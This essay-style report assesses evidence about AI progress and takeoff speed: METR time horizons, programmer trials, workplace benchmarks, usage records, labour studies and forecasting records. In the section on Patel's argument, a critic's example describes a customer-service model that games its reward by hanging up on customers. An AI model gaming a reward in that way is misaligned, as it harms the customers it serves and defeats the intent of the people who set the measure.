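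Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times if it doubled every seven months.

That is a large acceleration, but not yet a runaway. METR fitted several curves to data from models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, the shape a runaway would have. The doubling time has shortened since then, and the data could fit either a single change of pace or the start of growth that keeps speeding up.

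The time horizons estimated for individual models are much less certain than the trend. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take the number literally. According to a January note by METR (2026), intervals had usually spanned about a factor of two in each direction, but they widened as fewer tasks remained that the best models couldn't do. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

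Timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. A model's measured time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed the set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

These errors mostly shift the trend line up or down without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

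If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks look shorter than they are, and the horizon has grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this possible bias.

### Whether ten times as long is ten times as hard

The newsletter Understanding AI notes that GPT-2 could do tasks that take people about two seconds and GPT-5 could do tasks that take them about three hours, so GPT-5 could handle tasks 5,400 times "harder". That figure is a ratio of time horizons, which measure task length, so it doesn't show how much more able GPT-5 is.

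Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to work out how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

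GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025, so much of the growth in between came at task lengths where extra length added little difficulty. Sceptics can fairly say that the chart overstates progress in those two years. But the horizon has since kept doubling, and faster than before, in the range where each doubling is harder, so recent progress looks better on Fithian's scale than the straight line suggests.

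Another critique, *How to game the METR plot*, argues that the smooth trend is close to a tautology, because once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost inevitably continue the line. This is partly right. If the tasks in a set take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and each year's new model solves one more, the horizon will double each year because of how the tasks are spaced. But the assumption doesn't determine how quickly developers release models that solve the next task, and that pace has sped up. The critique's stronger point is that developers actively try to improve at the kind of task METR uses.

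### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update also included open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Designing a good experiment is much more central to AI research than speeding up a program, so this result supports the sceptics' view that progress on checkable work overstates progress towards automated research. But there is some evidence that models' judgement is improving. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*,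 welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, because the scores depend on a few experts' opinions.

OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks its own employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap. Naam estimates a model's METR horizon from its score on Epoch's index and compares this with the company's internal figure, both at 80% reliability. The METR-based estimate is 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as a similar one from Google. For the best models as of 1 September, Naam's estimate is 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal figure is about 12 minutes.

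The direction of this gap is convincing, but its size may not mean much. An 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with length, such as unclear instructions or a request that nobody could fulfil. Take the model in the table above, with its 80% horizon of 2 hours, and suppose that some requests fail whatever their length:

| Requests that fail whatever their length | 80% time horizon |
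|---|---|
| None | 2 hours |
| 10% | 54 minutes |
| 15% | 24 minutes |
| 19% | 4 minutes |
| 20% or more | None |

The model is equally capable in every row. An employer would still notice the difference, because a failed request wastes time whatever caused it. But a 33-fold difference in horizons doesn't mean real tasks are 33 times as hard, and the difference could shrink quickly if employees learned to give clearer instructions.

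### Trials with programmers

A time horizon describes a model working alone. To measure how much AI helps people, METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of METR's paper. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They chose the tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

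The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The trial is a reason for caution about all self-reported gains, including those reported by Anthropic's staff. But the programmers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5, and correcting a reported fourfold gain by that factor still leaves a gain of about 2.7 times. Nobody knows whether the bias is the same for people who supervise several agents at once.

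The 19% slowdown is no longer a good estimate of AI's effect on experienced programmers. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, and collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI and new recruits an estimated 4% faster, though both confidence intervals include a slowdown.

METR (2026) said in February that these results were unreliable and probably too low, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30 and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a programmer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the programmer holds back the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured effect of AI will be zero.

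METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*), but it called its data only very weak evidence for how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, found signs that the speedup varied widely. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted that AI would help a lot, and 25% for the developer who gained most. If the tasks missing from the data resemble those where developers expected the most help, the true average is higher than 6%.

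METR has since tried a design that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

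This is a big difference between two models from the same year, on a real AI development task. But it was a single, well-specified task, so the participants never had to decide whether the work was worth doing. The study also timed only human effort, so it doesn't measure how much of the speedup would remain if the participants had to share scarce chips.

### Tests that resemble paid work

Employers need code that does more than pass tests. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. In its November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported that the model scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison. METR has found that models do substantially worse on its own tasks when graders judge the work as a whole instead of only running automatic checks.

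Outside programming, the results depend very much on how complete a job the test sets. OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, both came out in the autumn of 2025 and make a useful pair:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Documents, spreadsheets, slides and similar products from 44 occupations | 240 projects from freelancers, such as animations, games and architectural designs |
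| Question for the graders | Is the AI's product at least as good as a professional's? | Would a reasonable client accept it? |
| GPT-5's score in 2025 | 39% | 1.7% |

These scores are out of date. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval's tasks. The older scores are still instructive because they differ so much for the same model. GDPval gives the model the relevant files and asks for one product. A freelance project can take days and involves many files in unusual formats, and a client can reject the whole project over a single corrupted or missing file. People could have cited the GDPval score to argue that AI was about to replace office workers, or the freelance score to dismiss AI.

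GDPval picks its fields by their share of the economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a mistake because AI's impact is so uneven. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, biology and AI research. This makes it a better choice for forecasting a takeoff, which depends mainly on AI research. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx but did badly at software engineering, one of the skills that AI research needs most.

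Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The models had to gather the background information themselves, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65%, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Epoch then tested the next versions of both. By then they held the top two places on its capabilities index, yet neither met the employee standard, and nor did any of the other four models in the comparison, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

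A score of 65% means that the models met about two-thirds of the grading criteria, not that AI could do 65% of the jobs. If a research article is wrong in a third of the ways that matter, someone has to find the errors, which can take as long as writing the article. But a modest improvement could suddenly make the work usable. The sample is also small, with only eleven tasks at one organisation.

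Hong and colleagues say models do better on benchmarks than at work because benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade and models are trained for the tests. They add that designers often set a benchmark's difficulty by what earlier models could do, without comparing it with human performance. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

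Tests of longer work also separate models that look similar elsewhere. ORGWorld simulates nine-hour workdays in which an agent has to keep up with changing responsibilities and follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. The headline stresses the struggle, but Claude Fable 5.2's result is hard to square with the view that models can only do short, tidy tasks, even though real colleagues are less predictable than simulated ones.

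### One model, two scores

A test score depends on the software around a model as well as on the model, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. This test consists of small interactive games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

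The 100% score is better evidence that the model has the underlying ability, because a model without it would fail in any setup. That score is also more relevant to automating research, since a company trying to do that will adapt its software as much as it can. But the standard score is more informative about how a model performs without a specially adapted setup, which is what "general" intelligence usually means to people who doubt that machines have it. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks below Fable 5.2 on the standard score.

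The rise is hard to dismiss on either setup. The best standard score went from under 1% to 79% in eight months, on games designed to test things that models couldn't do.

### Diagnosis with and without a human user

Microsoft tested its system MAI-DxO against generalist physicians on simulated cases and published the results in *Science* in October 2026. The system and the physicians both had to question the patient and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%, so its advantage isn't confined to rare diseases that few doctors would recognise.

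In a randomised trial at Oxford, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public short descriptions of a medical problem and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could use one of three chatbots, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used their usual methods at home, such as a search engine. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same chatbots named one in fewer than 35% of cases, and did no better than people without a chatbot.

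The chatbots had the medical knowledge, but users left out important symptoms and often didn't pick the right condition when a chatbot mentioned it among several others. Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with simulated patients, whose results were better than those of real users and did not reliably predict them. This is a problem for any test that relies on simulated users, including ORGWorld's workdays.

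The chatbots in the Oxford trial are now several generations old. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, so the 35% isn't a fair estimate of their results with the public. But a stronger model won't necessarily fix the problem, because the old ones already gave the right answer 95% of the time on their own.

Microsoft measured how well a system diagnoses when it runs the whole investigation, and the Oxford team measured how much a chatbot helps someone who doesn't know what to tell it. Both results can be correct, but neither measures how useful AI would be in a hospital, where doctors would use it on patients they can examine. AI research currently falls between these two cases, because skilled people direct the agents and choose among their results. As companies hand over more of that direction, they lose less to miscommunication between people and models, but they depend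 more on the models' judgement. METR found in its newest tests that judgement was where the models were weakest.

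## How language models perform in everyday use

Records of everyday use show how much of a model's ability ends up in finished work, because people decide what to ask for and someone then has to do something with the answer. In a controlled test, the researchers choose the task and stop timing when the model has finished.

### What people ask for

By July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations and picked one message from each. Language models classified the messages, and no person read them. The researchers left out business and education accounts, people under 18, logged-out users, and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. The sample therefore represents consumer use better than business use.

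Nearly 80% of ChatGPT use was practical guidance, looking things up, or writing. About a tenth of messages were requests for teaching or tutoring, and only 4.2% concerned programming. At work, writing was the most common use, and about two-thirds of writing requests were to edit, translate or otherwise change the user's own text.

The number of work-related messages sent to ChatGPT more than tripled between June 2024 and June 2025, from 213 million to 716 million a day. Their share of all messages fell from 47% to 27% because other messages grew eightfold. The smaller share therefore doesn't mean that people found ChatGPT less useful for their jobs.

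For the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled Claude conversations every day instead of for one week at a time, and sorted them by what Claude produced. In ordinary chats and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, 17% of conversations produced an explanation, 15% a document or report, 11% personal guidance, and about a sixth code or other technical work. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends.

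How much people delegate depends on the product as well as the model. In chat and Cowork, a typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, the typical session that did so contained a single human prompt. Part of the difference in delegation remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. Step-by-step supervision may therefore reflect the chat interface more than what the model could do alone.

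Anthropic also surveyed users and matched about 9,700 of them to their usage data, and 86% of this group said AI made them faster. But frequent users who answer a survey are likely to be enthusiasts, and about 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. METR's first trial with programmers also showed that people can feel faster while working more slowly, so company records are a better guide to output.

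### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

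The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and to about 1.5 times its pre-AI level at the amount of use reached in April 2026.

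The rest of the doubling came in months when everyone's output rose together. Better models, automated reviewers or something unrelated to AI may have caused that rise. In total, AI could therefore have multiplied output by anywhere from 1.5 to 2.09.

A target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The share of pull requests that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but weaker evidence that it stayed the same, because someone has to notice a fault before undoing it, and people were examining less of the code. The revert rate also leaves out problems that take years to appear, such as a program becoming hard to maintain.

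AI raised output by about 44% in projects started since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down on mature projects they knew well. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, though this may be because productive people use AI more.

He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry because the company did not limit spending on AI tools. The result is far above earlier estimates. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports a gain of 3.6% by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers.

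### Where the gains are lost

Accepted code is not yet a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier, then measured the tool's effect at each stage of production, including commits (saved bundles of related changes) and releases (packaged versions for people to use).

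Demirer and colleagues also fitted a model of how gains pass from one stage to the next. Suppose x times as much work arrives from the stage before, and people put in the same effort as they used to. The output of the next stage then changes by a factor of:

$$y = \left(0.75\,x^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, far below 1, so more code can only partly make up for a lack of human effort. y never exceeds 1.59, however large x becomes. The table's last column applies the formula to an extreme case where code is free and unlimited but AI does nothing else.

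| Stage | Measured, autocomplete only | Measured, all AI tools | Formula, unlimited free code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 times | 17.3 times | No limit |
| Files changed | 1.5 times | 3.9 times | 1.59 times |
| Commits | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 1.32 times |
| Pull requests | 1.1 times | 2.5 times | 1.20 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 times | 1.5 times | 1.14 times |
| Releases | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.09 times |

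With all the tools combined, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The release figure may be slightly low because it leaves out any contribution from agents that work unsupervised.

The loss is real, but its size can change. If AI did nothing but write code, even an infinite amount of code would raise releases by only about 9%. The measured gain is larger because agents also do some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards the finished product and that the gap may narrow.

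Code review is the clearest example of a human bottleneck. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled the gap. Other developers report the same pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

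More of the gain is lost after release. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no time to look for them, and the data can't distinguish these explanations.

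The two studies differ on whether better models increase the gains. The study by He and colleagues found no clear extra benefit for AI users after any of three model releases, but by then few developers worked without AI, so the comparison was weak. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code in its first weeks and saw its effect rise sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. If Demirer and colleagues are right, a better model soon makes its users more productive, but if the gains come mainly from practice, people will need time to benefit from each new model.

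### Wages and employment

Effects on pay and jobs should appear later still. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users an average of 3% of their time (a little over an hour in a 40-hour week), and little of that turned into higher pay. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations.

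Humlum and Vestergaard's revised paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, extends the analysis to two years after chatbots arrived and rules out average effects larger than 2%. The result also holds for heavy users and people in early-career jobs. Employers had mostly reorganised tasks, for example by asking staff to check AI's work. The study is strong evidence about chatbots up to about the end of 2024, but most coding agents came later.

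American payroll data are less reassuring about young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The decline was concentrated in jobs where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it, and it persisted when the economists left out technology firms. The 16% is a relative figure, so it doesn't mean that one in six young workers lost a job.

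Later evidence is inconclusive. An analysis by Yale's Budget Lab in October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Edlich and Slok of the investment firm Apollo also detected no effect on employment, but they found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in occupations that use AI heavily. The fall was largest among the lowest paid and insignificant among the highest paid. Chatterji and colleagues found that people in well-paid professions were the most likely to use ChatGPT for work, so something other than AI may explain part of the fall.

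AI may have reduced hiring in some entry-level jobs, but none of these studies found the economy-wide upheaval that the transformation claim predicts.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this kind of delay in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish three stages: inventing better AI methods, making useful products, and the slow process of people adopting those products and reorganising their work around them. The speed of the later stages depends on people, companies and laws, however quickly the methods improve. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They think AI may eventually change the economy as much as electricity did, but over decades.

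Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt factories around many small motors and changed how people worked.

ChatGPT reached about a tenth of the world's adults in under three years, but this is weak evidence against this account because the number of users is a poor measure of how much they depend on a tool. For example, a Danish worker can use AI to save an hour a week without reorganising their work.

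The software company partly fits the account, because announcing the target changed little and output grew as developers gained practice and the company rebuilt its review process. He and colleagues compare this with office computers, which brought benefits only after firms had changed their routines. But the company took ten months rather than decades. Software agents need no new buildings, and AI can do some of the reorganising, as the automated reviewers did. So electricity may be a poor guide to how long the delay lasts in work that people do entirely on computers.

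### From everyday results to the speed of a takeoff

Hundreds of millions of people use AI, but the effects on output and pay are small. Inferring from this that a takeoff will be slow means assuming that AI will have similarly small effects on AI research.

One reason is that there are too few AI researchers to show up in such statistics. Suppose an economy has 150 million equally productive workers, of whom 15,000 do AI research, and AI makes those researchers ten times as productive. Average productivity rises by only 0.09%. Even a change more than 20 times as large would have been too small for the Danish study to detect. Labour market data could therefore look almost flat during the first stage of an intelligence explosion.

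AI companies also face few of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Their staff know the tools, and most of their experiments don't need approval from customers or regulators. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked.

The everyday studies are more useful as evidence of how gains get lost between stages. Even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, while the pace at which its models improved only about doubled. A similar but more severe loss occurred on GitHub. An AI company that wants a much larger speed-up has to automate the later stages too, including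 decisions about which results to trust.

Slow adoption could also hold back a takeoff by reducing developers' revenue. If businesses gain little from AI, they will pay less for it, and developers will have less to spend on chips. But investors can cover the shortfall for a while, so this effect matters more over several years than over one.

### Patel's argument from narrow skill to general progress

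A reader who used AI at work every day told Dwarkesh Patel that he saw nothing like the progress Patel described, and asked whether Patel had a real job. In reply, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, largely granted the observation. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but thinks current models are worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics, he says, but it can't edit his videos. His argument does not require it to:

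1. AI is improving fastest where progress is easy to check.
2. AI research, like mathematics, has many checkable measures of success.
3. So AI may become excellent at AI research while it remains poor at most jobs.
4. Better training methods tend to improve many abilities at once.
5. So narrow skill at AI research could soon produce AI that is good at nearly everything.

Patel imagines a year with as much progress as the period from GPT-3 to GPT-6. If he is right, AI could be no use for most of a person's work and, about a year later, be able to do all of it.

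Some good examples support line 4. Google's researchers built the transformer to improve machine translation, and it also proved good at generating text and images. Developers first tuned reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, but the models became useful in many other fields. However, these are famous successes, and nobody has counted the methods that improved one test and nothing else, which are easy to forget.

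The speed is also a large extrapolation. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so the year Patel describes would need progress at about six times the normal pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about twice the normal pace.

### Who chooses the measure?

Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel quotes, objects to line 2. Someone has to define a worthwhile score before an AI can improve it, and a model may raise a badly chosen score through tricks. For example, a customer-service model rewarded for ending calls quickly may learn to hang up on customers. Wu argues that turning vague goals into measures that resist such gaming is "most of the game of making AGI", and that Patel skips over it by assuming that AI will automate the data.

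Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as a model's error in predicting unseen text, which is easy to calculate and has guided much past progress. He also suggests measuring how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on pre-1700 writing could work out general relativity. None of these measures depends on a particular way of building AI.

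Patel gives a similar answer about data. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training texts and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. AI researchers can do this without being experts in law or medicine, so he thinks AI could do it too.

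This is a reasonable answer for the first stage of training, where a team can filter the data in two ways, train a small model on each version and see which predicts text better. It is less convincing for later stages such as reinforcement learning, whose benefits hardly show up in text prediction.

ARC-AGI-3 is already a close equivalent of Patel's video-game measure, and models improved on it very quickly in 2026. But Claude Fable 5.2, which did best on it with the standard setup, still fell short of what Epoch expects of its employees. The model also improved at many other things, which supports Patel, but its mastery of new games did not bring the general competence he hopes such measures will track.

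Even if Wu's objection is correct, AI may still make progress much faster by improving results on measures that people choose. The objection is more serious if progress depends on inventing new measures every few weeks, because models were at best borderline at designing evaluations in METR's latest tests.

### What usage records leave out

Usage records cover the models that customers have, which may be months behind the ones researchers use inside the company. In Anthropic's June data, Opus models handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork, so most of those conversations also provide little evidence of what Anthropic's strongest public models could do.

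The records also contain little evidence about abilities that few people use. One of the largest daily peaks in Claude's use is for recipes, at around 6 p.m., and a model that can prove a new theorem may be no better at suggesting recipes than one that can't. If one ChatGPT message in ten million had asked for help with original AI research in June 2025, OpenAI would have received about 260 such messages a day, but a sample of 1.1 million messages would probably have contained none.

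Outsiders can't easily look for such rare cases. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few companies hold most of the data on real use, and that the public collections are skewed towards casual conversations. Anthropic has begun to run some analyses for outside researchers, but it still controls the records.

Even a study that concentrates on research can be hard to interpret. Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions to study how scientists use Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Data analysis made up 34% of Claude sessions and 48% of Claude Code sessions, although the scientists considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results. Models may be worse at having ideas than at analysing data, but the difference in use could also arise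 because a good idea may take one session to produce and fifty to test.

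## Forecasting records and expert opinion

Tests and usage records describe existing models, but a takeoff would happen in the future. We can decide whose expectations deserve more weight by comparing what sceptics and believers predicted a few years ago with what happened.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts for the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Four of these questions were about AI's results on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

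| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, sooner than either group had expected. The superforecasters were further off, but the experts also thought a gold medal unlikely, and the result favours their forecast over the superforecasters' by less than four to one.

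The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. This fits the sceptics' view that progress is slower where people have to build physical plants, although two technologies are a tiny sample.

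Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. Someone who was right about the olympiad is therefore not obviously a better guide to what happens after AI automates research.

### A scenario written in 2021

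In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story about AI called "What 2026 Looks Like". In *evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025), a reviewer picked out 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 completely right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. The share that was completely right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024.

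The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. For example, the reviewer marked Kokotajlo wrong for predicting that the hype about chatbots would fade in 2024, while a commenter thought he was exactly right. The reviewer had the impression that the technical predictions were better than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had tended to underestimate what AI could do.

Kokotajlo reviewed his scenario in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had correctly predicted that developers would lose interest in ever larger models and let models work for longer before answering, and that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026. He had expected far more AI propaganda than people have noticed, and enough new chip factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage got worse. Some of his other dates were too late. *Introducing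 AI 2027* notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024 as he had predicted, and that AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025.

Collier suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo called this a myth and replied that chatbots had spread even faster than he predicted. But people can start using a chatbot without building a chip factory, so his reply does not address how long factories take to build.

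This is an impressive record for a scenario that Kokotajlo never meant as a set of firm predictions. But many people made forecasts in 2021, and we hear most about the ones that came true. The scenario also stops in 2026, before any takeoff, so it shows that he understood the trend but not that he knows when it will change.

### Mathematics and other surprises of 2026

Some critics used to call language models "stochastic parrots" that only recombine phrases from their training text. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this claim, because no training text contains their proofs.

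On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's user community certified it the next day.

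These results show that language models can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. Where the ideas came from is less clear. Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis until near the end. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method after hearing about his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

According to Live Science, about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, or roughly a century of continuous work by one agent. In the growth models, a runaway is less likely if extra artificial researchers mostly repeat each other's work. The Navier–Stokes proof suggests that thousands of agents can usefully work on one problem, at least when a computer can check their steps.

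The proofs refute predictions that AI would soon stop improving at hard reasoning. But AI research can rarely be checked as reliably, so sceptics who expect AI to be much weaker at choosing what to study may still be right.

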